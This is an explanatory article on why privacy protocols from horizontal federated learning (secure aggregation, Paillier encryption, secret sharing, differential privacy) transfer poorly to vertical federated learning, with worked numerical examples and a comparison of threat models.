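# Why privacy protocols built for horizontal federated learning transfer poorly to vertical federated learning

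## What do horizontal and vertical federated learning exchange, and which tools protect it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold, without any party handing its data to the others. Each party computes on its own records and sends out only the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where a keyboard that predicts the next word has to learn from what people type, including passwords and private messages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Machine Learning*, extended the idea to companies and sorted its cases by how the data is divided among the parties.

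Their classification starts from a table in which each row is a record, usually a person, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. One column may hold the label, which the model has to predict. In horizontal federated learning, the parties hold different rows of the same columns. The standard example is a pair of regional banks, which serve different people but record the same features because they run the same business. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different columns for the same rows. An example is a bank and an online retailer in the same city. Most residents are customers of both, and the bank knows their income and credit rating while the retailer knows what they browse and buy.

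Horizontal training can link millions of phones or a handful of organisations. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) notes that vertical training usually joins a few organisations from different industries, which are more willing to cooperate because they do not compete. For instance, the Chinese bank WeBank works with an invoice agency to build risk models for its business customers. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from advertising, where the platform knows a user's interests but only the shop knows whether a click led to a purchase.

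### One horizontal round

Suppose two regional banks, North and South, want a model that predicts whether a borrower will miss a payment. A server coordinates them. At the start of a round it sends both banks the current model, a list of weights $w_t$. Each bank runs the model on its own borrowers, compares the predictions with what happened, and computes a gradient: a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction and rate at which the average error would change if that weight changed. The banks send their gradients to the server, which averages them in proportion to the number of records and moves the weights a small step the other way. McMahan and colleagues write the update as

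$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k ,$$

where $g_k$ is party $k$'s gradient, $n_k$ the number of its records, $n$ the total, and $\eta$ the step size.

Suppose North has 6,000 borrowers and South has 2,000, and for one model weight North's gradient is 0.4 and South's is −0.2. The average gradient, weighted by number of borrowers, is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.25, so with a step size of 0.1 the model weight falls by 0.025. A single bank with all 8,000 records would take the same step, because the gradient of an average error is the average of the gradients.

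In practice, each party takes many training steps on its own data between messages. Under Federated Averaging, which McMahan and colleagues proposed, the parties then send their updated models to the server, which averages them. In the paper's experiments this cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with the one-step version. With either method, each upload contains one number per model weight. One of the test models, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, has 199,210 weights, so a party sends 199,210 numbers however many records it holds. When training ends, both banks have the complete model and each can use it alone.

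### One vertical round

Now the bank and the retailer want the same prediction. The bank is the label party because it knows who missed a payment. The retailer is a feature party, with columns to contribute but no labels. Many papers call the label party the "active party" and a feature party a "passive party". There can be several feature parties, and a label party may have no features of its own. Some protocols add a coordinator, a third party that manages encryption keys.

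Neither company can compute a gradient by itself, because the retailer has no labels and the bank lacks half the inputs, so the two have to work customer by customer. Before training, they find the customers they share through private set intersection, a protocol meant to show each side only the common records. At each training step, the bank picks a small batch of these customers and sends their identifiers to the retailer.

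The simplest model is logistic regression, which multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products into a score $z$, and turns the score into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Since the score is a sum over columns, each party can compute its own part. Khan, ten Thij and Wilbik (2022), in *Vertical Federated Learning*, set out the procedure: the feature parties send their partial scores to the label party, which adds them to its own, computes the error, and returns the derivative of the error with respect to the score. For logistic regression this derivative, the residual, is the predicted probability minus the label. Here is one step for two customers, with one feature on each side:

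| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's feature: savings, in thousands | 2 | 4 |
| Bank's partial score (weight −0.2) | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Retailer's feature: purchases on credit | 3 | 1 |
| Retailer's partial score (weight 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Sum of the partial scores | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Predicted probability of a missed payment | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Label (1 = missed a payment) | 0 | 1 |
| Residual | 0.69 | −0.60 |

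The retailer sends 1.2 and 0.4 and gets back the residuals 0.69 and −0.60. It multiplies each residual by its own feature and averages the results to get (0.69 × 3 − 0.60 × 1) / 2 ≈ 0.74. With a step size of 0.1, it lowers its weight from 0.4 to about 0.33. The bank does the same with the savings column, gets −0.51, and raises its weight from −0.2 to about −0.15. Each company has improved its half of the model without sending that half to the other.

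A neural network replaces the single score with something richer. Each party $k$ runs a network of its own, the bottom model $G_k$, on its features for customer $i$. The output is an embedding $h_i^k = G_k(x_i^k; \theta_k)$, a list of perhaps a few dozen numbers. The label party feeds everybody's embeddings into a top model, which makes the prediction, and works backwards from the error $\ell$: it updates the top model, computes the gradient of the error with respect to each embedding, and sends every feature party the gradients for that party's embeddings. The feature party finishes the calculation with the chain rule, as in the general procedure that Liu and colleagues give. Write $v_i^k$ for the gradient that arrives from the label party for customer $i$, and $J_i^k$ for the table of derivatives that shows how each number in that customer's embedding changes with each weight of the bottom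 model. The feature party can work out $J_i^k$ from its own network. The gradient for its weights is then

$$\sum_i v_i^k J_i^k ,$$

summed over the customers in the batch. Logistic regression fits the same scheme, with embeddings one number long and a top model that only adds and converts to a probability. Tree models differ more: there the parties exchange statistics that let the label party choose the best feature to split on.

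The data exchanged in a vertical round therefore belongs to individual people. With embeddings of 64 numbers, a batch of 100 customers requires sending 6,400 numbers in each direction, and one pass over 100,000 shared customers takes a thousand such exchanges. The traffic grows with the number of customers and continues after training. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the label party has to broadcast a customer's identifier and collect fresh embeddings from all the feature parties whenever it wants a prediction, since each party holds only its own piece of the model.

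### Encryption that allows addition

Even in horizontal federated learning, the messages can reveal private information although the raw data stays on the device. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a next-word model. Such a model typically has at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary, and the gradient of that weight is non-zero only if the user typed the word. Anyone who reads a single phone's update can therefore list the words its owner typed recently. The server needs only the sum of the updates, and most protective tools for federated learning exploit this.

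With two parties, a sum protects little, because either one can subtract its own value from the total to find the other's. Suppose a third bank, East, joins North and South, and the three banks' gradients for one weight, scaled to whole numbers, are 12, 7 and 5. The server should learn only their sum, 24.

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The scheme that federated learning papers use most, devised by Pascal Paillier in 1999, permits two operations, as OpenMined's *What is the Paillier cryptosystem?* explains: adding two encrypted numbers, and multiplying an encrypted number by a known one. The public key is a number $N$, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt $m$, a party picks a random $r$ and computes

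$$c = g^m \, r^N \bmod N^2 .$$

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds their exponents, and so adds the encrypted numbers. For example, a toy key might have $N = 5 \times 7 = 35$ and $g = 36$. North encrypts 12 with $r = 2$ and gets 228, South encrypts 7 with $r = 3$ and gets 1097, and East encrypts 5 with $r = 4$ and gets 674. The server multiplies the three ciphertexts modulo $35^2 = 1225$ and gets 1034, which anyone who knows the primes can decrypt to the sum, 24. Raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies the encrypted number by the exponent. South's 1097 squared is 459 modulo 1225, which decrypts to 14. Real keys are thousands of bits long because a small $N$ like 35 is easy to factor.

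The protection depends on who has the private key. In the horizontal case, the banks can share it and keep it from the server. In the vertical protocol for linear regression that Yang and colleagues describe, a coordinator has it. The retailer encrypts its partial scores and sends them to the bank. The bank adds its own partial scores and subtracts the labels without decrypting anything, then returns the encrypted residuals. The retailer multiplies each residual by its own unencrypted feature values, sums the products and adds a random mask. The coordinator decrypts this masked gradient and sends it back, and the retailer removes the mask. The bank follows the same steps for its own weights. The protocol works because the residual in linear regression is the sum of the two partial scores minus the label.

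### Secret sharing

Secret sharing needs no key. A party splits a number into random-looking pieces and gives each piece to a different server. Suppose three servers work with remainders after division by 100:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total, modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North's pieces | 58 | 31 | 23 | 12 |
| South's pieces | 90 | 45 | 72 | 7 |
| East's pieces | 14 | 66 | 25 | 5 |
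| Each server's sum | 62 | 42 | 20 | 24 |

Each server adds the column it received and publishes the sum, and the three sums add up to 24. Any two operators could pool their columns and still learn nothing about North's 12 beyond what the total reveals, since the missing piece could be any number from 0 to 99. All three together could recover every private value. Privacy therefore depends on the servers belonging to organisations that will not collude.

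In Adi Shamir's threshold version of secret sharing, some of the pieces are enough to recover the secret. To share 12 so that any two of three holders can recover it, the owner picks a line with a random slope that crosses the vertical axis at 12, say $12 + 5x$, and gives the holders its heights at $x = 1, 2, 3$, which are 17, 22 and 27. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the 12, while a single point is consistent with every possible secret. (The real scheme does this arithmetic modulo a large prime.) Servers can add shared numbers without exchanging messages, but they have to communicate to multiply them. Protocols for secure multiparty computation, which compute a function of several parties' inputs and reveal only the output, combine additions and multiplications to compute whatever else a model requires.

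### Secure aggregation with masks that cancel

Sending pieces to several independent servers is inconvenient on a phone network, and Paillier encryption is slow. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) introduced a protocol that needs only one server and became the model for later work on secure aggregation. Every pair of parties agrees on a random number, which one party adds to its input and the other subtracts from its own.

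North and South agree on the random number 35, North and East on 61, and South and East on 18. Again working modulo 100, North sends 12 + 35 + 61 = 8, South sends 7 − 35 + 18 = 90, and East sends 5 − 61 − 18 = 26. Each message on its own is effectively random, but the three add up to 124, which is 24 modulo 100. For a gradient with a million entries, each pair would need a million random numbers, so the pair uses Diffie-Hellman key exchange to agree on a short seed, which a pseudorandom generator expands into those numbers.

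Phones sometimes go offline. If South's message never arrives, the server gets 8 + 26 = 34 instead of 17, the sum of the other two inputs, because South's message contained the masks that would have cancelled 35 and 18. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each party give the others threshold shares of its secret key at the start. The surviving parties send the server their shares of South's key, and the server uses them to rebuild the masks and remove them.

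That repair can expose a party that was merely slow. Suppose South's 90 arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks. The server can compute 90 + 35 − 18 modulo 100, which gives 7, South's private figure. To prevent this, each party adds a second mask that it draws alone and also splits into shares for the others. For each party, the server may then request shares of either the key or the second mask, and an honest party never reveals both for the same party. A server that follows the protocol learns only the sum, even if it pools what it sees with a group of parties smaller than the threshold. The protocol adds a modest amount of communication. With 1,024 users and vectors of about a million 16-bit entries, each user sends 1.73 times as much data as without protection. With 16,384 users and vectors of about 17 million entries, each sends 1.98 times as much.

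### Differential privacy

Encryption, secret sharing and masks all hide the inputs while a computation runs, a property that Jin and colleagues call input privacy. They do nothing about what the finished result reveals. If a model has memorised one borrower's record, adding up the updates in perfect secrecy still publishes that model. Output privacy requires something else, and the usual answer is differential privacy. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

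$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

A bank publishing how many of its borrowers missed a payment, say 240, can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 10 to the count. One borrower changes the true count by at most one, so any published figure is at most $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ times as likely with that borrower in the data as without. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is zero. Smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy. Later processing of the published figure cannot weaken the guarantee.

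Training a model with this guarantee requires adding noise at every step. The common method, DP-SGD, computes the gradient of each record separately and shrinks any longer than a limit $C$, so that no single person can move the total by more than $C$. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry, and divides by the batch size. With $C = 1$, the one-number gradients 0.5, −0.8 and 4.0 become 0.5, −0.8 and 1.0 and sum to 0.7. Noise with standard deviation 1 would obscure that sum. In a batch of a thousand records, the same noise shifts the average by about 0.001, which is why differential privacy suits large batches. An accounting rule adds up the privacy loss over all the steps.

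### How horizontal systems combine the tools

Horizontal systems use both masks and noise, because masks protect the inputs and noise protects the output. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) describes a multi-year effort to combine federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy in Google's Android keyboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) review the system behind it in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. Phones computed gradients, and secure aggregation kept the server from reading individual ones. Google combined secure aggregation with distributed differential privacy, in which each phone adds a little noise, too little on its own to protect that phone, and the sum contains the full amount. Gboard's language models used DP-FTRL, a training method that correlates the noise from one round to the next, and a phone could contribute only once in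 a set period, for example six days.

In the system that replaced it, phones encrypt their training data and upload it to Google's servers, where the training runs inside trusted execution environments, processors that keep their memory hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which program they are running. A key service releases decryption keys only to programs that the phone approved before uploading, and a public log lists those programs for outsiders to inspect. The system still adds noise, but one program now adds it centrally.

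The change improved coverage and privacy. For a Japanese language model, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones available over 38 days had contributed under the old system, while the new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each arm, an English model from the new system matched the production model on typing speed and on how often users changed its suggestions. It used a third of the privacy budget (0.215 against 0.641 on a scale related to $\varepsilon$) and trained in three weeks instead of two months. Google kept secure aggregation in its design for collecting usage statistics. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) combines trusted processors with a new secure aggregation protocol.

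For model training, though, the new system no longer uses masks between phones. Its input privacy depends on the processors and the key service, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known limitations that affect its security guarantees.

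## Why is adding up encrypted updates not enough when features are split?

Secure aggregation and additive encryption both produce a sum. In horizontal training that sum is the gradient, so a server that learns only the sum can still train the model. In vertical training the gradient is also a sum, but no party can compute any of the terms alone, because each one depends on data held by another company. Logistic regression is the simplest model that shows this dependence.

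### The gradient with split records and with split features

Logistic regression measures the error on record $i$, with label $y_i$ and predicted probability $p_i$, as

$$\ell_i = -\,y_i \ln p_i - (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i) .$$

The derivative of this error with respect to $p_i$ is $(p_i-y_i)/(p_i(1-p_i))$, and the derivative of $p_i$ with respect to the score $z_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$. Their product is the residual, $p_i - y_i$. The derivative of the score with respect to each weight is the matching feature, so record $i$ adds $(p_i-y_i)\,x_i$ to the gradient.

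When two banks, North and South, hold different borrowers, the total gradient is

$$g = \sum_{i \in \text{North}} (p_i - y_i)\,x_i \;+\; \sum_{i \in \text{South}} (p_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

Each bank can work out its own sum alone, and the server only has to add the two.

Now let party A be a retailer and party B a bank that also holds the labels. Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data*, write the data as one matrix that does not exist in any one place, since each company has only some of its columns. The score splits accordingly into partial scores, $z_i = z_i^A + z_i^B$, but the gradient for the retailer's weights does not split:

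$$g_A = \sum_i \big(\sigma(z_i^A + z_i^B) - y_i\big)\, x_i^A ,$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The retailer has $x_i^A$ and $z_i^A$. The bank has $z_i^B$ and $y_i$. Every term multiplies a retailer's feature by something that depends on the bank's data.

Suppose a customer made two purchases on credit, has 4 thousand in savings and missed a payment. The retailer's weight is 0.35 and the bank's is −0.05.

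| Quantity | Value | Retailer knows it | Bank knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's partial score | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Bank's partial score | −0.2 | no | yes |
| Score | 0.5 | no | no |
| Predicted probability | 0.622 | no | no |
| Label | 1 | no | yes |
| Residual | −0.378 | no | no |

The retailer lacks the −0.2 and the label. The bank lacks only the 0.7, but without it the bank would get a probability of 0.450 and a residual of −0.550. The correct residual is −0.378, so this customer adds −0.378 × 2 ≈ −0.76 to the retailer's gradient and −0.378 × 4 ≈ −1.51 to the bank's.

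The companies cannot apply $\sigma$ separately and add the results, because $\sigma(0.7) + \sigma(-0.2)$ is 0.668 + 0.450 = 1.118, which is not a probability. Paillier encryption lets the bank add two encrypted partial scores to get an encrypted 0.5, but the bank cannot then compute an encrypted $\sigma(0.5) = 0.622$, because Paillier allows only additions and multiplications by known numbers, and $\sigma$ is nonlinear. Linear regression avoids this problem because its residual needs only additions, but its gradient still contains the products $z_i^B x_i^A$, which multiply the bank's number by the retailer's number for the same customer.

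The parties also cannot replace the residuals with their total. Suppose the batch contains a second customer, with five purchases on credit, savings of 45 thousand and no missed payment. The partial scores are 1.75 and −2.25, which add up to a score of −0.5, and the residual is 0.378. The two customers' residuals add up to zero, so a retailer that used only the total would leave its weight unchanged. Its actual gradient, summed over the two customers, is −0.378 × 2 + 0.378 × 5 ≈ 1.13. Each residual must be multiplied by the same customer's feature before the results are added, so the computation needs one residual per customer.

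### Two parties can always subtract

Masks that cancel can still hide the partial scores while a server adds them. With two parties, though, either one that learns the total can subtract its own partial score to get the other's. If the total is 0.5, a retailer with a partial score of 0.7 computes 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, which is the bank's partial score, and the bank can compute the retailer's as 0.5 − (−0.2) = 0.7.

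A neutral server that withholds the total does not solve this if it returns the residuals. The retailer receives −0.378. A negative residual means the label is 1, so the probability is 0.622. Inverting $\sigma$ gives $\ln(0.622/0.378) \approx 0.5$, and the retailer subtracts its 0.7 as before.

When two parties add up their encrypted values, each can subtract its own value from the total to recover the other's. In horizontal federated learning, a bank that does this recovers an update that mixes thousands of borrowers, but in vertical federated learning the recovered number describes one person.

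Adding more companies makes it harder to work out one company's score by subtraction. *Privacy Preserving ID3 over Horizontally, Vertically and Grid Partitioned Data*, a 2008 paper on decision trees, describes an older secure-sum protocol by Kantarcioglu and Clifton and requires more than two parties for it. The first party adds a random number to its value and passes the result on, each of the others adds its own value in turn, and the first party then subtracts the random number. If a phone company with a partial score of 0.3 joins the bank and the retailer, the total is 0.8, and the phone company can work out only that the other two scores add up to 0.5. But if the phone company and the bank share their scores with each other, they can again work out the retailer's 0.7.

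Even a large group of companies does not provide the protection that a large group of phones does. Bonawitz and colleagues imagined about 10,000 phones in each training step, drawn from ten million, so that the server would learn that somebody had typed a certain word but not who. If ten companies add their partial scores for a customer, the sum hides what each company contributed, but it is still that one customer's score.

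Cai, Chai and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Forward Aggregation for Vertical Federated Neural Networks*, make the subtraction fail with only two parties by hiding the label party's own share from it. At the start, the retailer picks a secret weight, say 0.10, and sends it to the bank encrypted with Paillier. The bank's true weight of −0.05 is then the sum of this hidden 0.10 and a visible −0.15.

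For the customer with savings of 4, the bank computes the visible part, −0.6, and an encrypted 0.4. It subtracts a random number, say −0.8, from the encrypted 0.4 and sends the result to the retailer, which decrypts 1.2. The retailer adds its own 0.7 and sends back 1.9. The bank adds −0.6 and −0.8 to get the correct score, 0.5. It can then subtract the visible part to get 1.1, the sum of the retailer's 0.7 and the 0.4 that the bank cannot read.

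The protection lets the parties join their networks after one layer instead of five, which preserves more detail from the raw features. On two text datasets and one product dataset, the method reached accuracies of 90.9%, 83.9% and 77.4%, compared with 86.4%, 79.8% and 72.9% for an ordinary split network. A model trained on the pooled data reached 91.3%, 83.6% and 77.5%.

The bank still learns every customer's score, and it sends the gradients back unprotected. The hidden weight also stays the same throughout training. Cai, Chai and colleagues argue that infinitely many masks are consistent with what the bank sees. That is true for one customer, but over many customers the bank collects values that all contain the same hidden weight times a savings figure it knows. A regression could estimate that weight if the two companies' features are unrelated. The product data had 100,000 items and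 only about 130 features per party, so a party in the bank's position would have far more equations than unknowns.

### When a party goes missing

Horizontal protocols are designed to handle routine dropouts. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) defines the server's task as recovering the sum of the surviving users' results, and its framework adjusts communication to the dropouts that occur. The partial sum is good enough because it is a valid gradient on a slightly smaller sample.

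If one party's contribution is missing from a vertical sum, the total is wrong for every customer. If the retailer's connection fails, the total for the example customer is −0.2 instead of 0.5, and the bank would train as if no customer had ever bought anything on credit.

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Vertical Federated Learning*, ran into this problem with FATE, an open-source framework. In horizontal training a server can discard late gradients, but FATE's third party decrypts each company's gradients separately instead of adding them up, so discarding one would leave that company without an update. Discarding a company's partial scores would distort everybody's residuals. They had the label party stop waiting after a set number of replies and fill the gaps with values from the previous iteration. This cut the communication overhead by 14% to 65%, depending on the network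 and on how many parties could be late. They worked out the method for squared error, where the residual is linear in the partial scores.

Li, Yao and Liu (2023), in *FedVS*, recover the missing addend exactly. Before training, every party secret-shares its whole dataset with the others, and in each round it secret-shares its current model. All parties compute on the shares, and the server reconstructs the sum of everyone's embeddings from the replies that arrive in time. The sum therefore includes the late parties' embeddings. With $N$ parties, the method tolerates up to

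$$N - 2(K+T-1) - 1$$

late ones, where $T$ is the number of parties that may collude and $K$ is the number of segments into which each party cuts its data.

With the smallest settings, $K = T = 1$, the server needs at least three replies to reconstruct the sum. It can therefore do without thirteen replies when there are sixteen parties, one when there are four, and none when there are three. With two parties it cannot reconstruct the sum at all. The method therefore offers least to the small partnerships typical of vertical learning.

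It also restricts the model. The bottom models must be polynomials, which reached 88.2% accuracy in a test on clothing images, compared with 90.5% for a convolutional network with the same number of layers. The parties must also average their embeddings instead of placing them side by side, because side-by-side embeddings produce no sum for a protocol to hide.

### Masks on partial scores

*Efficient Vertical Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Qiu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the masking protocol to vertical training. Its system has a label party, several feature parties and a separate aggregator. Pairs of parties agree on masks that cancel out, as phones do in the horizontal protocol. The label party picks a batch and encrypts each customer's identifier so that only a feature party with data on that customer can read it.

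Each party then multiplies its features by their weights, adds its mask, and sends the result to the aggregator. The aggregator adds the messages and gets one total per customer, which is a list of 64 or 128 numbers in the experiments. It applies the non-linear functions to these totals without encryption, so the protocol avoids computing $\sigma$ on encrypted values. In the backward pass, the parties mask their gradients, and the aggregator adds them and sends the sum to the label party.

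The masks hide one company's partial scores from the aggregator, even if it colludes with some of the other feature parties. If it colludes with all the others, it can work out the remaining company's scores, as with the phone company and the bank. The aggregator still sees the total for every customer and receives the true labels from the label party. Qiu and colleagues assume that this is safe because the labels arrive without identifiers. But a feature party can decrypt the identifiers of its own customers, so if it cooperates with the aggregator, the two can match labels to people by their position in the batch.

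The feature parties may be able to learn labels without the aggregator's help. In the paper's description of the backward pass, a party computes its gradient "after receiving the label". If feature parties do receive labels, they learn the label of every customer they can identify. Sending residuals instead would not be much safer, given what the retailer could infer from −0.378.

The protection of the gradients depends on how the test divided the data. The four feature parties formed two pairs, and both members of a pair held the same columns for different customers, which is a horizontal split inside a vertical one. Two companies therefore contributed to the gradient for the age column, for example, and the masks hid each one's share. If a single company held the column, everyone else would add zero, and the label party would receive that company's own gradient for the batch.

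Such gradients can be sensitive. *Is Vertical Logistic Regression Privacy-Preserving?* (Hu et al., 2022) analyses open-source frameworks that obtain local gradients in the same way. It concludes that any framework relying only on homomorphic encryption may carry severe privacy risks, and recommends adding differential privacy.

The protection takes little computing time. Qiu and colleagues measured one setup phase and five training rounds on three datasets. On a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign data, protection accounted for 15% of the label party's traffic and 16% of a feature party's. It added about 0.2 seconds of processor time for the label party and 0.12 seconds for a feature party. They describe this overhead as relatively small, although the added time was about three quarters of the feature party's total processor time because the models were tiny.

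The best-known figure for the masked protocol is a speedup of 910 to 38,000 times over homomorphic encryption. It comes from a separate test, not a full training run. The test multiplied a batch of eight-number rows by an eight-by-eight table of weights, in Python code without optimised matrix operations. The two methods also protect different things. In the masked protocol, each party multiplies its own features by weights it can read, and only the addition needs protection. Encrypted protocols can also multiply a party's features by a residual that the party cannot read, which takes far more computation.

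### How far the horizontal tools apply

Jin and colleagues wrote in 2026 that existing privacy-preserving mechanisms for federated learning, such as secure aggregation, "do not apply to VFL" (vertical federated learning). They argue that no party can compute the model's output or its own update alone, and that the shared model need not be an average of the parties' models. Their claim is correct for secure aggregation as a finished protocol, since it requires each party to already have a complete update.

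The cancelling masks carry over to vertical learning more easily, as Qiu and colleagues' system shows. They work for the forward pass if the first shared layer sums the parties' contributions, there are at least three parties, and everyone accepts an aggregator that sees the totals. Jin and colleagues cite earlier vertical designs based on secure aggregation, but object that these lack differential privacy, so an attacker could use the trained model to find out whether a person's record was in the training data.

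Their own protocol also keeps the aggregator from seeing the totals. The parties secret-share their embeddings and labels among three servers, which compute the predictions and each record's gradient without reconstructing any of them. The servers then shrink long gradients and add noise to the sum, as in DP-SGD, before they release anything. They can add up the gradients without exchanging messages, but they have to communicate to do the multiplications, activation functions and divisions that come before.

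## Who are the adversaries, and what can each of them see?

A threat model is a set of assumptions about who might attack a system, what the attacker can see, and what the attacker is willing to do. Research on both horizontal and vertical federated learning distinguishes semi-honest parties from malicious ones. A semi-honest party, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages or altering its data.

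The term "semi-honest" describes only how a party behaves, and what that party can see differs greatly between horizontal and vertical training. Under the horizontal definition in *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), a semi-honest attacker sees the aggregated gradient but no other participant's own gradient, while a semi-honest company in vertical training receives a separate message about every customer.

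The table compares the roles when the parties use neither encryption nor noise, except where it mentions secure aggregation or a coordinator. The horizontal rows follow the list of actors in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019). The vertical rows draw mainly on the roles that Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning*.

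| Role | Sees in training | Sees at prediction | Would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Horizontal:** server | Each client's update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Nothing, if clients run the model themselves | The records behind an update |
| **Horizontal:** client | Its own data and labels, and the shared model in each round it joins | Its own predictions | Other clients' records |
| **Horizontal:** outside user | Nothing | The model's answers, or all its weights if the model is on the user's device | Whether a person was in the training data |
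| **Vertical:** label party | Labels, its own features, and every feature party's embedding for each customer | A fresh embedding from each feature party, and the prediction | Feature parties' data and bottom models |
| **Vertical:** feature party | Its own features, the identifiers in each batch, and a gradient for each customer | The identifier of every customer being assessed | Labels, the label party's model, other parties' features |
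| **Vertical:** decrypting coordinator | Whatever it decrypts, such as masked gradients | Each party's output, if it also combines them | Either side's data, for itself or for a partner |
| **Vertical:** outside user | Nothing | Predictions only | Whether a person was in the training data, and what the parties know about them |

Outside users are the only group that sees less in vertical learning than in horizontal learning. A horizontal model may end up on hundreds of millions of devices, and anyone with full control of one device can read the weights. A vertical model is split among companies, so no single company can leak all of it.

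### A business partner takes the server's place

In horizontal learning the main suspect is the server, which usually has no training data of its own. Designers sometimes trust it because of who runs it. The main version of the protocol in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) allows for collusion among clients but assumes that the server will not join them. The stated reason is that large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run such servers, while clients may be anonymous individuals.

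In vertical learning, the label party acts as the server (Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi, 2024, *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning*). The bank collects the retailer's messages and already has its own data on the same people. It also has a commercial reason to want the retailer's data. The label party usually pays the feature party for each record it queries (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*), so a bank that could reconstruct the retailer's columns would no longer have to pay for them.

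The small number of parties also makes collusion more dangerous. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) acknowledges that no protocol that reveals a sum can protect a client when the aggregator colludes with all the others, but considers this hardly realistic when clients are many and widely spread. When there are only two companies, the aggregator has to collude with only one to expose the other's input. Two companies also can't run a protocol that needs an honest majority by themselves, because if one is corrupt, the other is not a majority. The three-server design by Jin and colleagues tolerates one corrupt server, so two companies that adopt it need at least one outside operator.

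Encryption requires someone to hold the decryption key. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that federated learning does not normally include an outside key holder who does not collude with the server. The participants can instead split the key among themselves, so that they must cooperate to decrypt anything.

Some vertical protocols are private only if the coordinator doesn't collude with a participant. In the linear regression protocol described earlier, the retailer uses a random mask to hide its gradient from the coordinator, but it sends its encrypted partial scores to the bank unmasked. If the bank forwarded them, the coordinator could decrypt the partial score of every customer in the batch. Liu and colleagues list a published attack on encrypted logistic regression that recovers a feature party's data with the help of a corrupt coordinator.

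The coordinator is typically a company that sells federated learning as a service, according to Huang and colleagues, so it may have a commercial relationship with one of the parties. Yu and colleagues note that the label party often acts as the coordinator itself. If it then manages the only decryption key, the retailer loses the protection of a separate key holder.

### Each message concerns a known person, even after training

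Because the companies have matched their records, each can link every embedding or gradient to a particular customer. By contrast, a horizontal client receives only a model averaged over several participants. The matching itself can reveal private information, because it shows each company which of its customers are also the other's. Hayashitani and colleagues rate the threat of identity leakage as high in vertical learning and absent in horizontal learning.

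This also changes the meaning of membership inference, a standard attack that tries to establish whether a given person was in the training data. Yu and colleagues say it does not apply to vertical learning, because the parties already know which records they share. Jin and colleagues design their protocol to prevent it. The papers differ because Yu and colleagues study only attacks by participants, while Jin and colleagues also consider outsiders who query the finished model. If the training data consists of people who took out a certain kind of loan, a stranger who confirms that someone is in it learns that the person took out such a loan, which the bank and retailer already knew.

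Vertical prediction also needs fresh embeddings from every feature party. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an insurer that works with a wearable device maker and a healthcare centre. When someone applies for insurance, the insurer asks both partners for that person's embedding. The device maker can infer from the request that this customer may be applying, and the insurer receives new information about someone who may never have been in the training data.

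Both kinds of exposure continue for as long as the companies use the model. *PRIVEE* (2025), a defence for the prediction stage, assumes that the label party knows the whole joint model and uses the predicted probabilities to reconstruct the feature parties' data. In this defence, a coordinator alters the probabilities before releasing them. This again assumes an honest coordinator, which sees each party's individual outputs when it combines them.

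### Labels, models and the task become secrets

In horizontal learning, each bank has the labels for its own borrowers, and all the banks receive the same model. In vertical learning, one company holds the labels, which may be sensitive, such as diagnoses or loan defaults. The gradients that a feature party needs for training can reveal those labels.

The bottom models also need protection, because they are valuable to the companies that trained them and because a label party that knows the retailer's weights can work backwards from the retailer's scores towards its features. Yu and colleagues therefore treat model extraction as an attack that either side might attempt.

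Protocols differ in which of these secrets they protect. *VAFL* (2026), a protocol for training without gradient descent, is designed to hide each party's features but does not guarantee protection for labels or the model's outputs. Liu and colleagues classify designs that share the labels with all parties as a relaxed form of protection, weaker than the ordinary form, in which data, labels and models all stay with their owners. A claim that a vertical protocol is private therefore means little unless it specifies which information is hidden and from whom.

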